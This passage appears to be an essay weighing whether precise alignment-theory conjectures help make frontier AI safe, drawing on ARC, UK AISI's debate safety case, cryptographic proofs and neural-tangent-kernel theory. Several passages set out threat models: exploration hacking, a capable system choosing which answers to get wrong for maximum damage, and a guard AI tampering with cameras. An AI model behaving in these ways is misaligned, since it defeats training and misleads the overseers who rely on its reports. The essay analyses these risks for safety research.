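ARC could not turn its partial understanding of a trained network with 432 parameters into an estimate of the network's accuracy that was competitive with sampling. The network reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out the approximate role of five of its 16 neurons, including one that stores the largest positive number seen before the latest one. It also built a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. Sampling is hard to beat here because 10,000 runs of the tiny trained network give its accuracy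 to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would consider it "a major research breakthrough" to match sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection.

ARC can beat sampling on random networks with more than 65,000 weights, but in January it could not match sampling on a trained network with 432 weights. A model with a trillion parameters is about two billion times larger. ARC's methods for random networks work best on wide ones, so a network with 16 neurons may not fairly test what they could do with a wide trained network. Still, language models can easily do the tasks these small networks do, and ARC says that fully understanding the small networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model.

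### Matolcsi's obstacles

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its agenda. He then published a detailed account of the obstacles. He wrote that people at ARC usually gave their ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success, while he put it at about zero. He thought the work might still produce some useful technique.

The obstacle Matolcsi feared most was that some behaviour has no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and anyone inspecting its weights can find only that it learned this fact. ARC has to accept facts like this without explaining them, but Matolcsi couldn't see how to decide which facts to accept. If ARC also accepts "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" as a plain fact, it has learned nothing about whether the model is deceiving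 anyone.

He also worried that a program rewarded for finding good explanations could run out of time before reaching the part of the network that matters for safety. For example, a model might encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. The program could then spend all its time rediscovering Newton's theory.

Other behaviour depends on people or systems outside the model. When we expect to find food in a shop, we trust that competent people are trying to put it there. Matolcsi expected explanations of AI behaviour to need similar assumptions, but saw a danger in them. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond while its operators watch through cameras. The explanation "a competent system wants the cameras to show the diamond" fits an honest guard, but it also fits a system that has tampered with the cameras.

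One ARC researcher replied that the agenda might have a more modest goal, a theory of explanation good enough to apply to neural networks in general. The researcher later agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the problem of unexplained facts, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. Participants also considered replacing the real world with a neural network that generates realistic inputs, but the generator has the same problem because it has learned from real data too.

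After returning to ARC in 2026, Christiano replied that ARC had given up its earlier view that it might have to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. He now finds that idea frightening, because anyone who accepts the queen's value as a plain fact could accept "the model tells the truth" in the same way. ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, and only facts about the outside world may remain unexplained. For example, ARC should be able to calculate how much losing a queen hurts a chess program's chances against a given opponent, more accurately than by playing out games.

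On this view, ARC no longer has to decide which parts of a network deserve an explanation. It would build one explanation during training, about as large as the model itself, and leave unimportant details to the estimator's ordinary calculations. ARC would still have to choose which facts to learn about the data. Christiano prefers simple facts like "Obama follows Barack", which takes up a tiny part of a model, to ones like "the model always behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the whole model.

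His reply answers the question of where to draw the line. He acknowledges that it also makes the agenda more ambitious and says the changes move the difficulty to the earlier steps. So far, the main evidence on those steps comes from the work on tiny trained networks, where ARC got stuck at 432 parameters. Matolcsi thanked him for the update and said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond.

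Christiano also narrowed the claim about deployed models. If an AI system builds another AI system, ARC's method does not guarantee that the new one will be aligned. Developers would have to apply the method again.

### The assumptions in a safety case

The UK AI Security Institute wrote out its steps before it had finished the theory. Its plan relies on asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that an AI system will have some property if its training gets enough resources, such as good human data, time and network capacity. In its research agenda, UK AISI sketches a safety case based on debate and lists four claims that a developer would have to defend:

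- Training has taught the systems to play the debate game well.
- The game rewards correct answers when the systems play it well.
- The systems will behave similarly after deployment.
- Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

The theorems about debate support only the claim about what the game rewards. The claim about training also requires showing that a real training run ends near the equilibrium the theorems describe. Learning theory can show this for convex problems, where every downhill path leads to the lowest point, but training neural networks isn't a convex problem. A model might also deliberately avoid certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking.

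A guarantee that a system answers correctly most of the time may not be enough, because it doesn't restrict which questions the system gets wrong. Suppose a system answers a million questions a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong. Those 100 daily errors may be tolerable if they are scattered at random. But a capable system that could choose which 100 questions to get wrong might choose the ones where a wrong answer does the most damage. The error rate would be the same in both cases, so the guarantee can't distinguish them.

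The institute proposes ways to work on each gap. It suggests training one debater further while keeping its opponent fixed. If the fixed debater's rewards hardly fall, it probably wasn't holding back. For deployment, the institute suggests continuing to train the system on new questions, but warns that this is not enough where a single dishonest answer could be disastrous. It wrote in May 2025 that it was far from being able to build a safety case on asymptotic guarantees.

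Resolution says it does not aim to prove such guarantees for neural networks themselves, so it will need experiments to connect its theorems to real training runs.

### Three kinds of irrelevance

A conjecture may be irrelevant to frontier models because its assumptions don't hold for them. Researchers can test the assumptions on trained networks, preferably of several sizes. The 2024 experiments tested the assumption that activations are independent, and the method that relied on it still failed after extra runs. For debate, researchers could introduce small errors into arguments and measure how often the conclusion changes. Results on small models may not carry over to frontier ones, but a trend across sizes is stronger evidence than a single test.

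In other cases, the result holds for frontier models but safety does not depend on it. One example would be a perfect estimate of how often a chatbot outputs a particular token. As Wu and Hilton point out, a developer who feared that token could block it. The simplest check is to assume that the theorem is true and try to describe a dangerous system that satisfies it. The system that chooses its 100 wrong answers came from this kind of check. UK AISI describes an experimental version. One team trains a model to have a bad goal, and another applies an alignment method without knowing what the first team did. If the theorem's conditions hold and the model still has the bad goal, safety must depend on something else.

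A relevant result can also arrive too late or require too much computation to use. Researchers can check for the second problem by tracking how the computation a method needs grows with the size of the network. In ARC's tiny networks, the number of regions to check grows exponentially with depth, so it was clear long before anyone tried that explaining a language model this way would take too much computation. ARC also wants to watch a model's training from the start, but Matolcsi pointed out that a company might only be adding further training to a model it had built earlier. The company would then have to train a new model from scratch or do without ARC's method. Christiano expects that even a successful effort to delay dangerous AI would gain months or years, not decades.

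Refuting a conjecture can change what people believe and do. The discovery of obfuscated arguments, for instance, led researchers to spend years designing new rules for debate. By ARC's account, however, the probable failure of its conjecture about estimators' total error had little relevance to its agenda's prospects, though a proof might have had more. It therefore helps to ask, ideally before starting long work on a conjecture, what would follow from a proof and, separately, what would follow from a refutation.

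## Which benefits remain if the conjecture is irrelevant

Suppose researchers state a conjecture precisely and someone proves it, but it has no bearing on frontier models. The proof is still valid, so some of the four claimed benefits may survive. Which ones survive depends on whether the assumptions fail for real models, safety never depended on the result, or the result comes too late or takes too many resources to use.

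### The four benefits in turn

A precise statement still helps outsiders when its assumptions fail, because they can see what to measure. For example, anyone with a trained network can test whether two parts of its activations are independent. If a method needs too many resources to be practical, outsiders can often work that out on paper, provided the theorem states those requirements explicitly. They are in the worst position when a result is true of frontier models but safety does not depend on it. They will find no error however carefully they check, and their approval may make the result look more important than it is.

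A funder who pays for settled conjectures records a success each time one is settled, even if the result doesn't improve safety. An experiment can correct the record if the assumptions fail, and a cost estimate can correct it if the method is too expensive. If safety never depended on the result, correcting the record requires someone to think of a dangerous system that satisfies the theorem, and the funder can't know when people have tried hard enough to find one.

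Theorems that share a false assumption become irrelevant together, however many there are. The methods used to prove them may still work elsewhere, but somebody has to test them again. Meanwhile, the line of research tends to continue, because it already has trained researchers and a supply of open problems, and its next theorem is easier to reach than the first theorem of another approach.

Settling a conjecture ends disputes about what follows from its assumptions. If people disagreed about whether the assumptions hold, they will still disagree, though they can now describe the disagreement more exactly. For example, a proof of the no-coincidence conjecture that used an unnatural verifier would end the argument about the conjecture as ARC worded it, but would not advance the argument about explanations.

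| Benefit | Assumptions fail | Safety does not depend on the result | Too late or too costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can check | Yes, and they can test the assumptions | Yes, but the check is worth little | Yes, including the cost if the theorem gives it |
| Funders can judge | Misled until someone runs an experiment | Misled, perhaps for good | Misled unless the target included cost |
| Results accumulate | Methods may carry over, theorems do not | Perhaps useful for other purposes | Useful if later work cuts the cost |
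| Disputes end | Only disputes about the model | The wrong dispute ends | Only disputes about what is possible in principle |

Alignment theory is too young to test these answers, but two other fields have longer records.

### Security proofs in cryptography

Cryptographers have used exact definitions of security since the early 1980s. To prove a protocol secure, they describe it, define what an attacker can do, and state an assumption, such as that factoring large numbers is hard. They then show how to turn any successful attack into a way of breaking the assumption. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), Koblitz and Menezes argued that this approach is "often of limited relevance" to real systems. They added in *Another Look at Security Definitions* (2011) that even elegant definitions leave out many types of attack.

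Their later survey, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019), gives Bluetooth as an example. Two devices agree on a secret key by sending each other a point (x, y) on an elliptic curve. Each device multiplies the point it receives by its own secret number. Both arrive at the same point, and its x-coordinate becomes the key. To detect tampering, each device also calculates a six-digit code from the x-coordinates of the two points they exchanged and some random numbers, and the owner confirms that the codes match.

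In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a "rigorous proof of security" for this procedure. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann found an attack that worked on every implementation. The attacker replaces both y-coordinates with zero and leaves the x-coordinates unchanged. The codes still match, because the devices calculate them from the x-coordinates only. Multiplying a point whose y-coordinate is zero by any even number gives a special point that many devices store as (0, 0). Half of all secret numbers are even, so a quarter of the time both devices' numbers are even and both end up with the key 0, which the attacker knows.

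Lindell's theorem was about a slightly different protocol from the one in people's headphones. His proof treated the points as abstract objects without coordinates, so in his version the devices calculated the code from the whole point, and the owner would almost certainly have noticed the attack.

The precise statement allowed any expert to compare the two protocols during those nine years, but it did not ensure that anyone would. One general reason, Koblitz and Menezes suggest, is that people see little point in studying a protocol that someone has already proved secure. Once the attack was known, precision helped researchers say exactly where the proof and the devices differed, and so what to repair.

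Encryption on the web has a similar history. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that the method used in the TLS protocol was secure, but his model omitted the padding that fills out each message. Two years later, other researchers recovered parts of messages by sending altered versions and observing, perhaps from the timing, whether the recipient rejected them for their padding or for another reason. A new version of TLS made the two rejections look more alike. In 2011 a second group proved that version secure, assuming attackers could not tell the rejections apart, and in 2013 AlFardan and Paterson told them apart by measuring smaller timing differences. These results did accumulate, since each attack revealed something for the next model to include. But the process took more than a decade and relied on attackers who published their methods.

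Proofs can also guarantee too little about systems of a practical size. A well-known theorem by Oded Regev supports the security of one family of encryption schemes by showing that an attack on them could be used to solve the hardest cases of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points. For one reasonable choice of parameters, an attack that takes time T gives a solution to the lattice problem in time 2⁵⁰⁴ × T. If the lattice problem took 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, the theorem would not rule out an attack that took less than one step. UK AISI's and Resolution's asymptotic guarantees could have the same weakness, because they need not specify how much training is enough.

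The security proof for one signature scheme relied on the false assumption that no output of a certain function came from exactly one input. For a random function, about 37% of the possible outputs come from exactly one input. The theorem for SPHINCS+, another proposed scheme, relied on the same proof, so it was also too strong until the designers corrected it.

### Goldreich's reply

The cryptographer Oded Goldreich considered the original criticism "utterly wrong". In *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), he argues that rigour matters more in cryptography than in any other discipline, because attackers do things that designers did not expect. Designers who rely on intuition defend against the attacks they can imagine, but the only assumptions a designer can justify are about how much an attacker can compute.

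Goldreich blames the failures on bad definitions rather than on proofs. Some texts, for example, defined an encryption scheme as secure if nobody could work out the secret key. A "scheme" that ignores the key and sends every message unencrypted meets this definition. People proved that schemes met similarly bad definitions, and attackers later broke the schemes. Goldreich thinks the remedy is a better definition, and that a silly counterexample like this one is a good way to expose a bad one.

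He also defends deriving one unproved claim from another. Nobody can judge by intuition whether a complicated protocol is secure, but people can form a view about whether some calculations are easy to do and hard to undo. A proof that the protocol is secure if such a calculation is hard to undo makes the protocol's security easier to judge.

Goldreich's reply is a strong defence of definitions, and it applies to alignment. Researchers found the fault in the first definition of a stable debate because they had a definition to examine. But the reply covers the later Bluetooth case less well, because the fault there was in the description of the protocol. Goldreich also grants that a discipline cannot prove its own models suitable, and that their suitability "is a matter of intuition". The same is true of an alignment conjecture's relevance.

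The two sides are closer than their tone suggests. Koblitz and Menezes say they oppose only the hype around proofs, and they agree that proofs can rule out whole categories of attack. Goldreich agrees with them that researchers can take useful conventions too literally, and he would rather abolish the random oracle, a popular idealised model, because so many people mistake security in that model for real security. They disagree about what to trust when a proof is missing, and neither side gives the failure rates that would settle this. Goldreich says schemes based on intuition have failed far more often than schemes with rigorous analysis, but he gives no count. Koblitz and Menezes list dozens of failures among schemes that came with proofs, but they don't say how many such schemes held up.

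Cryptographers are corrected when people break real systems. Alignment researchers can run comparable tests on today's models, such as the one UK AISI proposes with deliberately misaligned models. But for a model more capable than its testers, the equivalent of the Bluetooth attack might be the disaster that alignment research is meant to prevent.

### Very wide networks

Deep learning theory offers a record of precise results about neural networks themselves. In 2018 Arthur Jacot and others introduced the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much training a network on one example changes its output on another. For a network f with many weights, the kernel is

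K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where ∇f(x) lists how much the output for x would change if each weight increased slightly. If K(x, x′) is 0.8, the network's output for x′ is 0.5 too low, and the learning rate (the size of the training steps) is 0.1, then one step on x′ raises the output for x by about 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04.

The kernel normally changes during training because the weights do. But suppose a network has 10,000 neurons in its last hidden layer, adds up their weighted outputs, and divides the total by 100, the square root of the width. To change the output by 1, training only has to move each weight by about 0.01, since 10,000 × 0.01 / 100 = 1. With a million neurons, the change per weight is only 0.001. In the limit of infinite width, the weights hardly move, and the kernel stays as it was before training.

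With a fixed kernel, training a network is equivalent to kernel regression, a classical method that mathematicians understand well. The problem is convex, so researchers can prove that training reaches the best solution. A safety case based on debate lacks this kind of guarantee. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) credits the kernel with one of the first rigorous links between network training and older, better-understood methods.

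The guarantee holds in the infinite limit, where the earlier layers stay almost exactly as they started, so the network does not learn features from its data. Features are the representations that the earlier layers pass to the last one, such as a pattern of activity that indicates a cat's ear. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that this limit "cannot be the crux of deep learning".

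By 2019 Chizat and Bach had already argued from experiments that the limit was unlikely to explain why networks succeed, as *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) reports. The same paper also reports that the kernel performed well on real data, and significantly better than other kernels. Because the evidence was mixed, work continued. Five years later, *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) still described the critics as growing in number. It added that theorists usually make the untrained network output exactly zero, because the theory predicts badly biased results from other starting points, while designers of real networks don't do this.

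Greg Yang and Edward Hu proved a "Dynamical Dichotomy", which says that under fairly general conditions, training an infinitely wide network can reduce to a fixed kernel only if its features don't change. According to *Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024), many people concluded that such models had no future. The paper disagrees, arguing that an infinitely wide network already contains every feature it could need, and presents a version with frozen features that performs as well as ordinary networks. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) goes further and proposes a definition of "feature" under which features do change in the infinite limit. The theorem still holds, but people now argue about what a feature is and whether features matter.

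This record fits the first column of the table. Outsiders could test the theory against real networks because its claim was definite, and they did so within about a year. The theorems explain little about how practical networks learn, but some of the mathematics has other uses. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) uses the kernel to look for features in networks far outside the range where the theory applies. The paper acknowledges that this approach began as a speculation.

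### From a limit to a recipe

Yang and Hu also asked how to set up a network so that its features still change during training, however wide it gets. Their answer was the maximal update parametrisation (µP), a set of rules for how each layer's starting weights and learning rate should depend on width. µP led to the best-known practical result of this line of theory.

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) explains the idea with a sum of n random numbers, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The sum has a typical size of about √n, so scaling it to a typical size of 1 means multiplying it by 1/10 for n = 100 and by 1/100 for n = 10,000. Using 1/10 for the larger sum would give a result ten times too big. But if the factor is written as α/√n, α = 1 works for both sums. µP rewrites a network's settings in a similar way, so that engineers can find the best settings on a small model and copy them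 to a large one, a method called µTransfer.

In 2022, µTransfer beat the published results of BERT-large, which has 350 million parameters, using settings found on a model of 13 million. The search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. µTransfer also beat the published results of the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 using settings found on a model of 40 million parameters, and that search took 7% of the compute used to train the GPT-3 model. *Tensor Programs V* called this the first major practical payoff of the theory in the earlier papers of its series. The payoff came from asking what the tangent kernel's limit left out, and that limit could not have produced it because settings do not transfer there.

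Developers adopted µP. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several openly documented language models that used variants of it, and notes that the GPT-4 report cites a key paper on it. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) called µP "a notable achievement of modern theory of deep learning".

Later experiments have undermined the theory's explanation of why the method works. µP is based on the assumption that in a wider network, the updates line up with a layer's inputs much better than the weights do, by a factor that grows with the square root of the width. For a network 16 times as wide, it therefore divides the learning rate by 16, which makes each update a quarter as large relative to the weights. Kosson and colleagues trained LLaMA-type networks and found that this factor soon falls to about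 one, whatever the width. Relative updates should then be the same size at every width. Engineers had already found that µP transfers well only with a particular form of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Kosson and colleagues show that this form cancels µP's reduction of the relative updates later in training, and that this is why the recipe works for most of the run.

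Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, give a different explanation. They tested all 16 combinations of the four differences between µP and the standard set-up. Almost all of µP's advantage came from a higher learning rate in the embedding layer, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. A standard network with that one change transferred its learning rate about as well as µP. They also list assumptions in the derivation that fail in practice, such as the assumption that the number of training steps is small compared with the width.

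Others question how widely the method applies. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, built artificial problems where transfer under µP provably saves computation and others where it does no better than tuning the large model directly. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared an extended form of µTransfer with a formula fitted to experiments. Under the formula, doubling the training data lowers the best learning rate by about 22%. The formula clearly did better on models of 4 and 12 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. They also found no significant benefit in giving the embedding layer its own learning rate. This is hard to reconcile with Kalra and Barkeshli's result, although their experiment compared final performance using an already well-chosen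 rate, while Kalra and Barkeshli's result concerns how well a rate transfers between widths.

So a method can outlast the theory that produced it, which is consistent with the table. Experiments were needed to show which part of the method made it effective, and the fitted formula that beat it did not come from infinite-width theory. The benefit was cheaper training for large models. By-products of alignment theory might likewise help developers build more capable systems without making them safer.

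### What proponents can still say

Christiano's main consolation is that if ARC's bet fails, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. Its researchers can test whether their methods beat sampling on small trained networks. This benefit depends on precision because someone has to fix a standard in advance, but that standard could be a score on a set of test networks rather than a conjecture.

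Stating a conjecture precisely can save work by exposing it early if it is false, but an irrelevant conjecture can be true. Researchers who prove one have a result to announce and no obvious reason to stop. The theorems about infinitely wide networks, for example, never failed as mathematics. ARC's conjecture about total squared error did fail visibly, yet ARC's view of its agenda barely changed.

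The Manifold prediction market question *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?* comes closer to a test of relevance. Mathematical success counts as a "no" if people do not consider the result directly applicable or central to alignment, while a failed agenda counts as a "yes" if its by-products lead to a substantial advance. These criteria are sensible but much less exact than any of ARC's conjectures, and the question's author declined to bet because the outcome would be partly subjective.

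Failures also become visible only if people are willing to look for them. Koblitz and Menezes point out that a researcher who refutes an unusual assumption may have broken only one proof. The protocol's promoters can quickly write another proof from a slightly different assumption, and the refutation no longer matters. They advise basing proofs on problems that are equivalent to breaking the protocol. Few alignment conjectures have such an equivalence. If someone refuted the no-coincidence conjecture through an accident of wording, ARC would probably publish a new version.

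Proponents also see value in finding obstacles. Resolution's founders plan to look for results that show how hard alignment is, as well as for solutions, and they chose to stay outside the AI labs partly because "we might need to yell". Koblitz and Menezes likewise say that difficulty in proving a protocol secure can point to a way of attacking it.

A guarantee is reliable only if its assumptions hold. A result that identifies an obstacle can still be a useful warning when its assumptions are false, as long as the real situation is no easier than the model. The example of the 600-digit number is a good warning because if the honest debater loses even before a perfect judge, a fallible one is unlikely to help. A warning is weaker if the model leaves out options that are available in practice. Goldreich describes zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without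 revealing anything else. They are impossible if all messages go one way, but possible under standard assumptions if the two sides can exchange questions and answers. Presenting the first result as a general obstacle would have discouraged people from looking for the interactive proofs.

This reply partly depends on precision, because impossibility theorems need precise definitions. Warnings in general don't need them, though. Barnes, for example, found the problem with debate by watching people argue.

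A third reply is that methods and trained people remain useful even if the conjecture is irrelevant. µTransfer is evidence that methods do, and ARC used formulas that other researchers had worked out for a different purpose. Exact statements made that reuse easier. Resolution expects some of the deep ideas in ambitious agendas to find more ordinary uses on top of existing language models. Training people is a weaker argument for precision, because any demanding research trains those who do it. Three years of experiments on real networks teach skills that alignment may need more than the ability to prove things about networks, which someone would learn from three years on infinite-width limits.

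Finally, theory may fail for different reasons than other approaches to alignment. Christiano argues that most current approaches could fail together. For example, very capable models might learn to pursue whatever is rewarded in training, however the training is designed, and then no adjustment to training would help. OpenAI gave a similar reason for supporting outside research, saying that "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" becomes especially important if today's dominant methods do not scale. Resolution believes that most safety research at the labs has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical.

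Suppose there is a 25% chance that a single cause defeats every current method. A new method that fails for the same reason leaves the risk at 25%, even if it works well otherwise. An unrelated method with a 10% chance of success reduces the risk to 22.5%. A method that will probably fail can therefore be worth more than an apparently better one, provided that it is unrelated to the current methods.

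This is a good argument for variety, but it has little to do with precision, because informal conceptual work or a new kind of experiment could be just as unrelated to current methods. Variety is a reason to pursue a conjecture before its relevance is known. Once the conjecture has proved irrelevant, it no longer protects anyone, so this benefit does not remain.

### What the effort displaces

Resolution itself says that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. Its founders also say that a shortage of experienced researchers to start new teams is one of the bottlenecks in spending money on alignment, and that they may worsen it by hiring from the same small group. They hope to have 40 to 80 staff within two years but don't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. With grants now as large as Resolution's, a wasted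 year of an experienced researcher's time may be a greater loss to the field than the salary.

How much the field loses by working on an irrelevant conjecture depends on who does the work. A complexity theorist who spends a month on ARC's conjecture probably would not have worked on alignment otherwise, so the field loses little. In contrast, ARC's total-error conjecture took about a person-year from one of the few teams that understand the agenda. Stating problems precisely can reduce this loss, because well-stated problems are the easiest to give to outsiders or AI systems. But this helps only if the experienced researchers then spend their own time on something else, such as whether the problem is the right one.

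Time is harder to replace. Christiano expects any delay in dangerous AI to be short, and he expects urgent threats to take up most people's attention while it lasts. He uses this to argue for starting ambitious theory now, but it also means the field doesn't have time for many long detours. He thinks the large majority of alignment work should aim at scientific understanding, and only a little at fundamentally new methods. The researchers who developed the theory of infinitely wide networks had years to find out what it left out, and nobody's safety depended on the answer.

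The remaining danger is that people mistake visible progress for safety, and precision makes this worse. Few people would treat an informal essay on alignment as a guarantee, but Koblitz and Menezes observe that non-specialists think they should accept a proved theorem without question and don't expect to understand it. Krawczyk's 2001 paper assured users that current implementations of the web's encryption protocol were safe. Koblitz and Menezes would like cryptographers to say "argument" instead of "proof of security", since people expect to be able to question an argument.

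A proof can even lead people to remove a protection. Krawczyk designed a faster variant of MQV, an existing method for agreeing on cryptographic keys, and left out a step that checked the other party's public key because his proof seemed to work without it. MQV's designers had included that step to block a known attack. The proof was flawed, and the same attack worked on some versions of the new protocol. An AI developer with a theorem about debate could make a similar mistake by switching off a monitor that the theorem appeared to make unnecessary.
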